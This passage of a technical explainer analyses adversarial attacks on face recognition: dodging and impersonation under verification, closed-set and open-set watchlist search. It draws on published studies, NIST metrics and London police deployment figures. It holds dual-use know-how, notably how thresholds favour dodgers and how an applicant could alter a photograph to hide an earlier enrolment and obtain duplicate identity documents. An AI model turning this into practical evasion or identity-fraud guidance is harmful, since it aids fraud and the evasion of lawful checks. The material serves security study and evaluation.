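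Ordinary errors may also account for some of the impersonations. On the Gradient Ascent-0 network, SI-FGSM had a success rate of 10.9%, while the network's equal error rate was 12.9%. If the organisers counted success at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal, the attack produced no more matches than unaltered photographs of strangers would have.

Still, the 2:1 ratio on the better networks differs from the results when the attacker knew the network. A change designed on one network may move the embedding away from the attacker's reference on another network without moving it towards the chosen victim's. The experiments also used different thresholds, which may also explain the difference, and the published results do not separate the two explanations.

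Dodging can also lose much of its success when the altered file goes through a realistic system. Parlayıcı and colleagues applied two attacks to 1,000 photographs and tested them on networks that the attacker had not used. When they only resized the whole photograph, the attacks succeeded 54.8% and 92.9% of the time. When they detected, aligned and cropped the face, as deployed systems do, the success rates for the same files fell to 24.3% and 86.0%. Cropping resamples the pixels on a different grid, which weakens a pattern tuned to the original one. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no clear drop for impersonation at properly set thresholds.

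### Patches in front of a real camera

Two recent studies tested dodging with patterns that people wore or held, and neither tested impersonation. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) printed a grey forehead pattern, called a Gaussian patch because it is made of blurred spots. They developed it using only the similarity scores from an ArcFace network and also tested it on other networks.

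They first inserted the patch digitally into benchmark photographs and compared it with two simpler coverings. The figures are the shares of genuine pairs that scored below the threshold.

| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Gaussian patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

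Nearly all of the effect on ArcFace comes from the pattern, but on FaceNet a piece of someone else's forehead produced most of the effect without any optimisation. A high dodging rate on an older network can therefore be due more to the network's weakness than to the attack.

In the physical test, ten people wearing the printed patch walked towards a camera in 60-second videos recorded indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Kaznacheev and colleagues call this verification, but it resembles identification more than a one-to-one check, because they compared the frames with whole databases of other people, to which they had added ten photographs of each participant. They give no physical results for a blank patch or an uncovered face. ArcFace still recognised the wearer in roughly a third of frames, so a door camera that checks every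 frame would probably admit them within seconds.

In the phone-screen test by Leonenkova and colleagues, from March 2026, the better pattern fooled the commercial camera in 56% of trials. A second version, without a smoothness requirement, succeeded in 48%. The camera still recognised the person when the screen in the same place was black, white or showed a random pattern, so the pattern's design mattered, not just covering the mouth. The camera's average confidence that a face was present was about 62, compared with 44 to 56 for the three older patterns, so the new patterns disrupted the comparison and did not simply hide the face.

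They also measured scores on MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for phones, by comparing each volunteer's portrait with and without a pattern. The two new versions lowered the average score to 0.15 and 0.17, and the three older patterns lowered it to between 0.20 and 0.30. At a threshold of 0.35, all five averages would count as successful dodges, but at 0.16 only the 0.15 average would. The commercial camera's threshold is unknown, so the 56% success rate against it applies only to that product at the setting tested.

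## Closed-set identification: choosing a name from a fixed list

*Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) gives the basic question of closed-set identification as "whose face is this?", which only makes sense if the person is certain to be on the list. In verification, the operator's threshold determines whether dodging or impersonation takes more effort. Closed-set identification has no threshold, so the relative effort depends on the other people on the list.

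The system can be a nearest-match search, which returns the name with the highest similarity score, or a classifier, which stores no references. Developers train a classifier on many photographs of each listed person, and it gives each name a probability. These probabilities add up to 1.

The classifier computes those probabilities from a raw score for each name by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the list contains Ana, Bea and Cleo, and Ana's photograph gives raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.936 for Ana, 0.047 for Bea and 0.017 for Cleo. If a pattern on Ana's glasses changes the raw scores to 3, 3.5 and 1, the probabilities become 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049, and the classifier outputs "Bea". Ana has dodged. She has also impersonated Bea if Bea was the intended victim, but if she wanted to pass for Cleo, the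 impersonation failed.

### Why a fixed list favours the dodger

On a list of N names, a listed attacker succeeds at dodging if the system returns any of the N − 1 wrong names, but succeeds at impersonation only if it returns the victim's name. Every successful impersonation by a listed person is therefore also a successful dodge, so the smallest change that achieves a dodge is never larger than the smallest change that achieves an impersonation. In verification, a successful impersonation need not also be a dodge, so impersonation could require the smaller change at low thresholds.

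The angles from the verification example show the difference. Suppose the attacker's photograph scores 0.7 against the attacker's own reference, 0.2 against Bea's and 0 against the chosen victim's, and that the three references are at right angles to one another. For another reference to overtake the attacker's, the embedding must turn by at least

arcsin((own score − other score) / √2).

The move is 21 degrees for Bea and 30 degrees for the victim. The dodger can be identified as Bea, but the impersonator has to make the longer move to be identified as the victim.

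A longer list tends to widen the gap between dodging and impersonation. With more people in the gallery, the best-scoring stranger is likely to resemble the attacker more closely, so the dodger has less far to move. The impersonator is still just as far from the victim, and some of the added people may outscore the victim. In the example, the attacker's and victim's references tie at 0.40, and anyone else who scores higher at that point would take first place instead.

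### The eyeglass frames of 2016

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested both dodging and impersonation with patterned eyeglass frames. They attacked three classifiers whose internals they knew. The largest was an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. They retrained its final layers to make two smaller classifiers, one for 10 people (five researchers and five celebrities) and one for 143 people (three researchers and 140 celebrities). The 10-person classifier correctly named 97.43% of ordinary test photographs, and the 143-person classifier 96.75%. The researchers had to be on the lists because a classifier gives anyone not on its list a wrong name even without an attack.

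They began with digital images, using three photographs of each attacker and picking the impersonation targets at random.

| Area changed | Names on the list | Attackers | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 2,622 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 143 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 2,622 | 20 | 100% | 91.67% |

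The whole-face changes averaged 1.7 on the 255-point pixel scale. Printing and scanning a pattern shifted its pixels by 22.9 on average, so these changes would not have survived being printed and worn. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image, but the attacker could change the colours within that area freely.

Sharif and colleagues suggested an explanation for the one result below 100%. On a long list, images classified as other people may lie between the attacker and the target, so the impersonator has to cross several boundaries instead of one. This is geometrically possible, but the evidence is thin. Twenty attackers with three photographs each make 60 attempts, so a 91.67% success rate means five failures, which could all come from two unlucky pairs of attacker and target. Impersonation also succeeded every time on the same list when the attacker could change the whole face, so the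 failures occurred only when changes were confined to the eyeglass frames.

Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera. They stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 images. The last column of the table counts only images in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold.

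| Names on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First author | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 10 | Second author | 97.22% | The first author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 143 | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
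| 143 | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of images and impersonation in 16% to 100%. The lowest dodging rate overstates the attack's success, because the first author's standard frames never fooled the 10-name classifier and the 80% came from larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The first author was the only person who wore glasses in that classifier's training photographs, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with that name.

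The average impersonation rate was 64% on the 10-name list and 72% on the 143-name list, so these results do not show that a longer list protects against impersonation. With three wearers and six targets, the choice of target affected the rate far more than the number of names did.

A smaller test on Face++, a commercial service, shows that impersonation can be harder than dodging when the attacker doesn't know the network. The researchers trained the service to recognise the same ten people. Randomly coloured glasses immediately made it misname several images, so the researchers did not pursue dodging further. Impersonation required a guided search that used the service's confidence scores. The search succeeded for all four pairs tested, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair, though only with digital images.

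### What a probability threshold changes

An operator can make a classifier withhold its answer unless the top name reaches a minimum probability. For the 10-name classifier, Sharif and colleagues chose 0.85, which accepted 92.31% of genuine test photographs with no false acceptances. For the 143-name classifier, they chose 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of genuine photographs with a false acceptance rate of 0.4%.

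The threshold stopped impersonations in which the target only narrowly ranked first. It reduced the second author's success at impersonating the first author from 88% to 75%, and both 16% results to zero. It had no effect on the two impersonations that had always worked, where the target's average probability was at least 0.90.

The same threshold helps a dodger if "no answer" counts as success. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most one name can exceed 0.5. At any threshold T above 0.5, the conditions therefore reduce to:

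- dodging: the attacker's own probability is below T
- impersonation: the victim's probability is at least T

These are the two inequalities from verification, with probabilities in place of similarity scores. In the made-up example, Bea's 0.592 is below the 0.85 threshold, so the classifier returns no name, and Ana still dodges but no longer passes for Bea. A weaker pattern that left Ana's own name first at 0.8 would also let her dodge, though it would fail without the threshold.

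Sharif and colleagues did not recalculate their dodging rates with a threshold, but adding one could only have left those rates unchanged or raised them. Their accuracy figures show how often a threshold makes the classifier miss people who are not trying to evade it. On the 10-name list, the classifier misnamed 2.57% of ordinary photographs without a threshold and failed to accept 7.69% with the threshold at 0.85. When the researchers tried to eliminate false acceptances on the 143-name list, the acceptance of genuine photographs fell to 41.42%, so an undisguised person would have gone unrecognised more often than not.

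If the dodger needs the system to return some other name, the threshold is an obstacle, as it is for an impersonator.

### The follow-up study of 2019

The same team published a longer study, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019; preprint 2018). It used two network designs, VGG and OpenFace, each trained once on a list of 10 people and once on a list of 143. The team also trained a separate network to produce frames that looked like real eyewear and fooled the classifier.

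As a control, the researchers added generated glasses that contained no attack to ordinary photographs and counted the errors. The 10-name VGG classifier misnamed the wearer 7.81% of the time, and the 143-name one 26.87%. They matched the wearer to a randomly chosen target only 0.79% of the time with 10 names and less than 0.01% with 143.

The number of possible wrong names explains much of this difference. If 7.81% of images receive a wrong name and there are nine wrong names, a randomly chosen target should be returned for about 0.87% of images, which is close to the measured rate. With 142 wrong names, an error rate of 26.87% gives 0.19% per target, and the measured rate was even lower. Accidental errors can therefore look like successful dodging while producing almost no impersonation.

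The researchers suspected that some people never wore glasses in their training photographs. After they added glasses to half of the training images, accidental dodging fell to at most 4.60% on the VGG classifiers. On OpenFace, a much smaller network, the rate remained at 14% on the short list and 22% on the long one, even with heavier training of this kind.

They tested their new method, their 2016 method and PGD against the retrained classifiers. PGD is a standard attack, which they limited to changing each pixel by at most 12% of its range. Their conditions for success were stricter than in 2016. A dodge had to bring the classifier's probability for the attacker below 0.01, and an impersonation had to bring its probability for the target above 0.92. Each cell below gives the result for dodging first and impersonation second, for digital images.

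| Classifier | New method | 2016 method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 names | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 37% / 10% |
| VGG, 143 names | 100% / 88% | 100% / 98% | 53% / 3% |
| OpenFace, 10 names | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 43% / 13% |
| OpenFace, 143 names | 100% / 90% | 100% / 88% | 85% / 11% |

The stronger methods dodged successfully every time, so the effect of list length is visible only in their impersonation results. Impersonation became somewhat harder on the longer lists. PGD's dodging rate rose on the longer lists and its impersonation rate fell, as expected from the geometry. However, only the rise in dodging from 43% to 85% is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty, and the 143-name OpenFace classifier was weak, naming only 86% of ordinary photographs correctly.

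For the physical test, the same three researchers wore printed patterns on 3D-printed eyeglass frames and turned their heads through a wider range of positions. The percentages are shares of video frames, and the last column counts the frames in which the target's probability exceeded the classifier's threshold.

| Classifier | Wearer | Dodging | Target (number of targets tried) | Impersonation | Above threshold |
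|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 names | First author | 100% | A colleague (1) | 100% | 74% |
| VGG, 10 names | Second author | 96% | Brad Pitt (1) | 100% | 96% |
| VGG, 10 names | Third author | 97% | Milla Jovovich (2) | 88% | 0% |
| VGG, 143 names | First author | 98% | Alicia Keys (2) | 89% | 41% |
| VGG, 143 names | Second author | 100% | Daniel Radcliffe (2) | 3% | 0% |
| VGG, 143 names | Third author | 100% | Ashton Kutcher (2) | 28% | 0% |
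| OpenFace, 10 names | First author | 81% | Brad Pitt (2) | 28% | 23% |
| OpenFace, 10 names | Second author | 100% | A colleague (1) | 98% | 95% |
| OpenFace, 10 names | Third author | 100% | Brad Pitt (2) | 65% | 55% |
| OpenFace, 143 names | First author | 100% | Carson Daly (1) | 60% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 143 names | Second author | 100% | Eva Mendes (2) | 53% | 39% |
| OpenFace, 143 names | Third author | 97% | Aaron Eckhart (4) | 99% | 25% |

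On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of frames and impersonation in 68%. Here the length of the list does seem to matter for impersonation, which averaged 80% on the 10-name lists and 55% on the 143-name lists. Dodging averaged 96% and 99%. With thresholds applied, the gap in impersonation widened, to 57% on the short lists and 18% on the long ones. The thresholds ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, however, so part of that difference reflects how the researchers tuned each classifier.

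The impersonation figures would be lower for an attacker who needed one particular victim. When an impersonation failed, usually because the design contained colours that the printer could not reproduce, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to obtain these 12 results and left the ten failures out of the average. A dodger does not face this problem, since any wrong name will do.

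Dodging was not easy with every method, though. When the researchers repeated the 2016 attack under the new conditions, its average success rate was only 67% for dodging and 31% for impersonation. The first author's dodging attempts with it all failed on three of the four classifiers. The training with glasses and the wider head movements could each have caused these results, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

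A dodger may also be able to use glasses designed from other people's photographs. The researchers generated ten pairs from photographs of 100 people on the 143-name lists. In digital tests, at least one of the ten pairs allowed 92% of the remaining people on VGG and 94% on OpenFace to dodge recognition. The researchers did not try shared designs for impersonation.

### The same attacks under two rules

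The eyeglass studies tested only classifiers, so they cannot show how much of dodging's advantage comes from the fixed list. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) comes closer because it tested the same attack methods under both threshold-based verification and nearest-match identification in a gallery of 400 people.

The researchers designed each patch on one network and tested it on others that they assumed the attacker did not know. These results are for their main method, with digital eyeglass frames on high-quality celebrity photographs.

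| Designed on → tested on | Dodging, verification | Dodging, identification | Impersonation, verification | Impersonation, identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → CosFace | 61.0% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 34.3% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 93.8% | 96.5% | 46.3% | 27.5% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 53.8% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 29.8% |
| CosFace → FaceNet | 95.5% | 96.8% | 52.5% | 36.3% |
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 35.8% | 48.3% | 27.5% | 9.0% |
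| FaceNet → CosFace | 34.8% | 40.0% | 24.5% | 12.3% |

In every row, identification made dodging easier and impersonation harder. For attacks transferred from CosFace to ArcFace, impersonation succeeded more often than dodging under verification but less often under identification. Patches shaped like a respirator mask produced the same shift. Even when the attacker knew the target network, ArcFace, the main method's impersonation rate fell from 100% under verification to 86% under identification, while dodging stayed above 99%.

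The threshold helps explain the shift. In verification, a dodger's own score has to fall below the threshold, but in a nearest-match search it has to fall below the best score among the 399 other people. The researchers chose thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on a public benchmark, and such thresholds are lenient. If a threshold accepts 1% of strangers, about four of the 399 will score above it, so the dodger can be misidentified while their own score is still above the threshold. An impersonator has to raise the target's score above the scores of those same four people. If the threshold were so strict that none of the 399 reached it, dodging would be easier under verification.

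On a fixed list, the best available dodging attack is never harder than the best impersonation attack, because every successful impersonation also counts as a dodge. A particular method can still do worse at dodging. In the study, patches made with an older method, designed on CosFace and tested on ArcFace, impersonated their targets in 12% of identification attempts but dodged in only 4.25%. Evidently, pushing a face away from its own reference on CosFace had little effect on ArcFace, while pulling it towards another real person's face transferred better.

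All three studies are dated. The OpenFace network of 2019 scored 92.92% on a benchmark where the networks in the 2021 study all exceeded 99%, and developers have improved their systems considerably since. But the 2025 forehead-patch test by Kaznacheev and colleagues shows that physical dodging also works against some newer networks.

### Why few large systems use a fixed list

Researchers often use closed lists because they are convenient. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) explains that benchmark designers build their galleries to contain every probe. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) reports that most academic work still assumes this, although real systems also process images of people who are not in the gallery.

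Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that only a fraction of the people in front of a real system's camera are enrolled in its gallery. An office door that used a nearest-match search without a threshold would open for every passer-by, because the search would give each of them an employee's name.

The name it gave would also mean very little. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, searched a gallery of 12,926 people with ten separately trained copies of one network. For good photographs of enrolled people, all ten copies almost always ranked the same name first. For people who were not enrolled, the ten copies together returned more than four different names on average. An investigator with surveillance footage cannot know beforehand whether the person is enrolled,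 and Pangelinan and colleagues warn that a false name can lead to a wrongful arrest.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) defines a closed-set test as a specific type of test and requires identification testing to include people who are not enrolled.

The closest large-scale use to closed-set identification is forensic search, in which the software returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to examine. *Deep Face Recognition* (2018), a survey of the field, links closed-set measures to such searches. As Phillips and colleagues put it, the question is then whether the right person is among the top n candidates, which changes both attacks. If the examiner sees 50 candidates, a dodger needs at least 50 other people to score higher than their own reference, instead of one. An impersonator only needs to get the victim into the top 50, but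 must then convince the examiner that the two faces belong to the same person.

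## Searching a watchlist that may not contain the person

Open-set identification, in which "no match" is a possible answer, covers more than police watchlists. Gyms that admit members by face alone use it, and so do agencies that check whether a licence applicant already holds a licence. A score may have to reach a threshold, as in verification, and a person's reference may also have to rank high enough against everyone else's, as in closed-set identification. How the operator uses the results determines which of these rules an attacker has to beat.

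### Two errors, counted per search

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, give the definitions that NIST uses in its tests:

- FPIR(N, T) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring T or higher.
- FNIR(N, R, T) is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person scores below T or falls outside the top R candidates.

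N is the number of people enrolled, T is the threshold, and the rank R is how far down the candidate list anyone looks.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 searches for enrolled people. In 20 of them the right person scores below the threshold, and in 5 more the right person reaches it but too many other people score higher. The FNIR is then 2.5%. The tester also runs 1,000 searches for people who are not enrolled, and 3 of those searches return somebody. The FPIR is 0.3%, even if one of the 3 returned four wrong names. FPIR doesn't depend on R, because a single wrong name is enough for an error. It normally rises with N, and NIST (2022) gives the formula.

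FNIR counts every failed search as a miss, including those in which the software never finds a face.

### Automatic and investigative modes

Grother uses one list of eight candidates to illustrate two ways of handling search results. The top two scores are 3.142 and 2.998, and the lowest is 0.016, on a scale unrelated to cosines. In automatic mode, which Grother calls "lights out", the threshold is 3.0, so the system returns only the first candidate and treats the result as correct. In investigative mode the threshold is zero, and a person reviews all eight.

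An investigative search returns a full list of candidates even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, so its FPIR is 100%, as Grother and colleagues point out. That is acceptable when detectives have one picture from a bank robbery and time to study the candidates, but it would be useless for a camera on a busy street, where every passer-by would bring up a list of suspects.

A threshold avoids those lists but misses more enrolled people. In the 2021 tests, NIST searched a gallery of mugshots of 12 million people. The best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. With a threshold that held the FPIR to one in 1,000, the two most accurate algorithms missed 3% to 5% of enrolled people, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. In thousands of searches, the right photograph ranked first but scored below the threshold.

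Algorithms have improved since then. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports an error rate of 0.07% for the best algorithm in 2025 on a mugshot gallery of 12 million. But for a given algorithm and list length, adding a threshold can raise FNIR but cannot lower it.

### How a listed person stays unnoticed

Consider first a person on the list who faces an automatic search. Write P for the probe and A₁ to Aₖ for the attacker's stored images. The attacker has dodged if

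s(P, Aᵢ) < T for every stored image Aᵢ.

With one stored image, dodging requires satisfying the same inequality as in verification, and a stricter threshold makes this easier. With more images, the attacker must score below the threshold against every one. Suppose a gallery holds two photographs of Ana, and her patterned glasses lower her score to 0.30 against the older one but only to 0.41 against the newer. At a threshold of 0.356, the search still finds her through the newer photograph.

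Grother and colleagues define two versions of FNIR for galleries that store a person's photographs separately. The "any" version counts a miss only if the search returns none of them, and the "all" version counts a miss if even one is absent. A dodger has to cause an "any" miss, which is harder. If a system merges someone's photographs into one template, the dodger has to defeat only one comparison. Of the 1.6 million people in one set of mugshots that NIST used, 80.1% had only one photograph, so multiple images would have protected against only a minority of potential dodgers.

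To avoid an alert, an attacker must score below T against every reference on the list, because a match with a stranger also raises one. A low FPIR suggests that avoiding matches with strangers is usually easy. However, testers measure FPIR on ordinary faces, and an adversarial pattern might match a stranger on the list more often than an ordinary face does.

In investigative mode, the attacker has to drop off the list of L candidates, as in the forensic searches described earlier. If the database holds several images of the attacker, all of them must drop off. Suppose the attacker is the first person in Grother's list, with a score of 3.142. Lowering that score to 2.99 defeats the automatic search, but only moves the attacker from first place to second in the investigative search. To leave the list, the attacker must score below the person who was originally ninth, whose score was at most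 0.016.

This difference is typical. At a strict threshold, very few strangers score as high as T, so an attacker ranked below eight strangers has usually scored well below T. The operator can also lengthen the list. Grother and colleagues give the example of a high-profile investigation in which staff request 1,000 candidates and review them all. If the gallery stores photographs separately, several pictures of one stranger can take up several places on the list, which helps the dodger a little.

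When the software includes the right face in its list of candidates, a reviewer must still pick it out to identify the person. Reviewers make mistakes, and a disguise that fails to fool the software may still fool them.

### Being taken for a listed person

An impersonator can succeed only if the chosen victim is in the gallery. In automatic mode, at least one of the victim's stored images must score T or higher. If the system reports only its best candidate, the victim must also rank first. Having several stored images of the victim helps the attacker, who needs to match only one of them.

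An attacker can succeed with a much lower score in investigative mode, because the victim only has to be among the L candidates listed. If Grother's eight scores came from a search with an unlisted attacker's photograph, the attacker would only have to raise the victim's score above 0.016 to get the victim listed, compared with 3.0 in automatic mode. The main obstacle would then be the reviewer who checks the list.

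Like FMR in verification, FPIR does not limit a prepared impersonator.

### Hiding an earlier enrolment

Duplicate checks are a common use of open-set search. *Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) lists duplicate identity documents as an example in its summary of Grother's talk. Before issuing a driving licence or passport, an agency searches its database with the applicant's photograph. For an honest first-time applicant, the search should return an empty list.

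An applicant who already has a record under another name must keep the new photograph's score against that older reference below T. This is dodging, even though the applicant gives a false name. The photograph should also resemble nobody else in the database, since a match with any record would send the application to a human reviewer.

Ageing may help the attacker, because faces change and old photographs score lower. How much it helps depends on the software. In the 2021 tests, the more accurate algorithms made fewer errors on photographs taken 18 years apart than mid-ranking algorithms made on photographs taken four years apart. Some countries also accept photographs that applicants supply themselves, according to Grother. An applicant can then alter the file before submitting it and doesn't need a pattern that works in front of a camera.

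Unlike a person walking past a watchlist camera, the applicant may later have to match the altered photograph at a border gate, because it becomes the reference on the new document. The photograph must therefore differ enough from the old reference to avoid a match, but resemble the applicant's current face closely enough to produce one. One photograph can do both because a search through millions of records needs a stricter threshold than a single comparison does. If the database search uses a threshold of 0.5 and the gate uses 0.35, a photograph that scores 0.45 against both the old reference and the applicant's live face is missed by the search and accepted at the gate.

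Staffing also affects the threshold. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers to check 10 cases an hour. Working around the clock, they could check 240 cases a day, so the office might aim for an FPIR of 0.024, which would produce 240 false alarms a day. With more reviewers, the office could lower the threshold, making it harder for an applicant to hide an earlier record.

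If the applicant succeeds, the database contains one person under two names. Grother says such labelling errors, along with twins and other siblings, explain why some supposedly different people receive very high scores in NIST's mugshot tests. A tester who trusted the labels would count a correct match between the two records as a false positive.

### What happens when nothing matches

A "no match" result has opposite consequences in access control and watchlist search. Grother and colleagues explain the difference by what the person implicitly claims. Someone who enters a gym or boards a cruise ship claims to be enrolled, so the system should usually return one name. It should usually return nothing for someone who passes a watchlist camera or applies for a first licence, because that person claims not to be enrolled.

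Dodging helps a wanted person get past a watchlist search, because staff review only the alerts and a person who matches nobody doesn't trigger one. It doesn't help someone trying to enter the gym, because the door stays closed to a person who matches nobody, and a member of staff may come to sort out the problem.

Impersonation can get an attacker into a gym if the system matches them to a member, but a match to a wanted person on a watchlist attracts the police. An attacker might still want that match to cause trouble for the victim or distract officers, but someone who hopes to pass unnoticed probably would not.

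The table sets out what each goal requires in the three tasks, with the two modes of open-set search on separate rows.

| Task | Dodging succeeds if | Impersonation succeeds if | When nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | the attacker's own reference scores below T | the victim's reference scores T or higher | the system rejects the claim |
| Closed-set identification | any other person scores higher than the attacker | the victim scores higher than everyone else | this can't happen, because the system always returns a name |
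| Open-set identification, automatic | all of the attacker's references score below T (and everyone else's too, if the attacker wants no alert) | at least one of the victim's references scores T or higher, and the victim ranks first if the system reports only one name | a door stays shut, but a watchlist stays silent |
| Open-set identification, investigative, L candidates | at least L other people score higher than the attacker | fewer than L other people score higher than the victim | this can't happen, because the system always returns L candidates |

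### A police watchlist in London

London's Metropolitan Police publishes figures for every use of its live face recognition system. According to the force, officers park a van with cameras at a chosen place, and the software compares people walking past with a watchlist. The software generates an alert only if it finds a match.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) covers almost 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026. The watchlist held between 14,874 and 18,800 entries, and the threshold was 0.64 every time, on the product's own scale. A few rows contain slips, but the totals are roughly as follows:

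| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Faces seen (the force's estimate) | 4.6 million |
| Alerts | 2,900 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 |
| Alerts recorded as true but unconfirmed | 50 |

The system therefore produced about one confirmed false alert for every 270,000 faces. Even if all the unconfirmed alerts were also false, the rate would be about one in 70,000. This measure is close to an FPIR but not identical, because a camera records many frames of each passer-by.

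The previous year's results were similar. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, or about ten people. Eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments between September 2024 and September 2025.

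These figures cannot show how many people on the watchlist the system missed. For example, it raised no alerts from an estimated 1,699 faces in Leytonstone on 5 August 2026, or from 2,953 faces in Shoreditch on 21 August. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist walked past, or perhaps somebody did and the system failed to match them. The published results would be the same in either case, and they would not show whether a miss came from a deliberate dodge or a turned head.

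To measure FNIR, testers would have to send people they know are on the list past the cameras. The low false alert rate cannot replace this test, because a strict threshold can keep false alerts rare while making dodging easier.

### Are open-set systems easier to attack?

The view that watchlists are especially vulnerable may come from *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework by Tong and colleagues, which concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Its main evidence is the percentage of dodging attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew neither the target network's design nor its training data.

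| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to the whole photograph | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Stickers on the cheeks and forehead | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Patterned face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The open-set systems did worse than the closed-set systems against every wearable pattern, but better against faint changes to the whole photograph. Tong and colleagues applied the wearable patterns digitally, though.

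But Tong and colleagues used "open-set" differently in this study. They called a system closed-set if the people in the test were also in its training data, and open-set if they usually were not. Their closed-set systems were classifiers with 100 names. Their open-set systems compared two photographs of the same person, at a threshold that gave an FMR of one in 1,000. They did not search a gallery or test people who were absent from one. In the terms used here, the experiment compared closed-set identification with verification.

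The result is still relevant to an automatic watchlist search, because a dodger with one photograph on the watchlist has to satisfy the same inequality as in the open-set tests. A large watchlist would also need a stricter threshold than one false match in 1,000 comparisons, which would make dodging even easier.

The size of the gap is less certain because each rate is based on 100 test photographs, and counting ordinary recognition failures as successful attacks may have inflated the figures for these older networks. The table covers only dodging, so it does not support the idea that watchlists are easier targets for impersonation. It also does not apply to investigative searches, where a dodger succeeds only if strangers rank higher in the results.

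### Checking whether the top candidate is the right person

A reviewer in an investigative search has the opposite worry to a watchlist operator's, that the first candidate may be someone other than the person in the search photo. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (August 2025) proposes a way to check this using the first candidate's other photographs.

If the candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. If the candidate is a stranger, one photograph may have come first because of a chance similarity in expression, beard or lighting. Their other photographs probably lack that similarity and should rank much lower.

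To test this, the researchers selected people with at least five photographs in the MORPH mugshot collection. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and searched twice, once with four of the person's older photographs in the gallery and once with none. They then trained a small neural network to tell the two cases apart from the ranks of the first candidate's three other photographs.

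For African-American men and AdaFace, a modern recognition network, this method was right 97.74% of the time. A threshold on the highest score was right only 71.35% of the time, and a stronger competitor, which merged the enrolled photographs before comparing them, reached 87.12%. The threshold's low accuracy partly reflects where the researchers set it, for an FPIR of one in 10,000. Half of the searches were for people outside the gallery. If the threshold correctly rejected almost all of those, as intended, it must have accepted only about 43% of the enrolled people. A more lenient threshold might have given a better overall result.

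The method also worked on poor photographs if the recognition network was good. In a second collection, where the probes showed people in sunglasses, it was right about 95% of the time with AdaFace but only 73% to 75% with the older FaceNet. On probes shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the results with FaceNet were close to random guessing.

The researchers did not test any deliberate attacks. An impersonator whose pattern imitates one photograph of the victim might be caught, because the victim's other photographs could rank far down the list. A pattern that brings the attacker's embedding close to the embeddings of all the victim's photographs would be harder to detect. The method also needs at least two enrolled photographs of the candidate, which many galleries do not have.

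The check could even help a dodger. If an enrolled person fools the search and a stranger ranks first, the stranger's other photographs will rank low, so the method will conclude that the person sought is not in the gallery. This protects the stranger from a false accusation, but it may also lead the investigator to stop looking for someone whose photograph is in the gallery.

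## How gallery size changes the attacker's task

A search compares the probe with every reference in the gallery, so an ordinary stranger is more likely to match somebody in a large gallery than in a small one. Operators usually respond by raising the threshold. That makes any particular person harder to impersonate, but also makes it easier for a listed person to go unrecognised.

### From one comparison to a million

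The standard formula appears in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. A comparison with one stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. A search returns nobody only if all N comparisons stay below it. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of that is (1 − FMR)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

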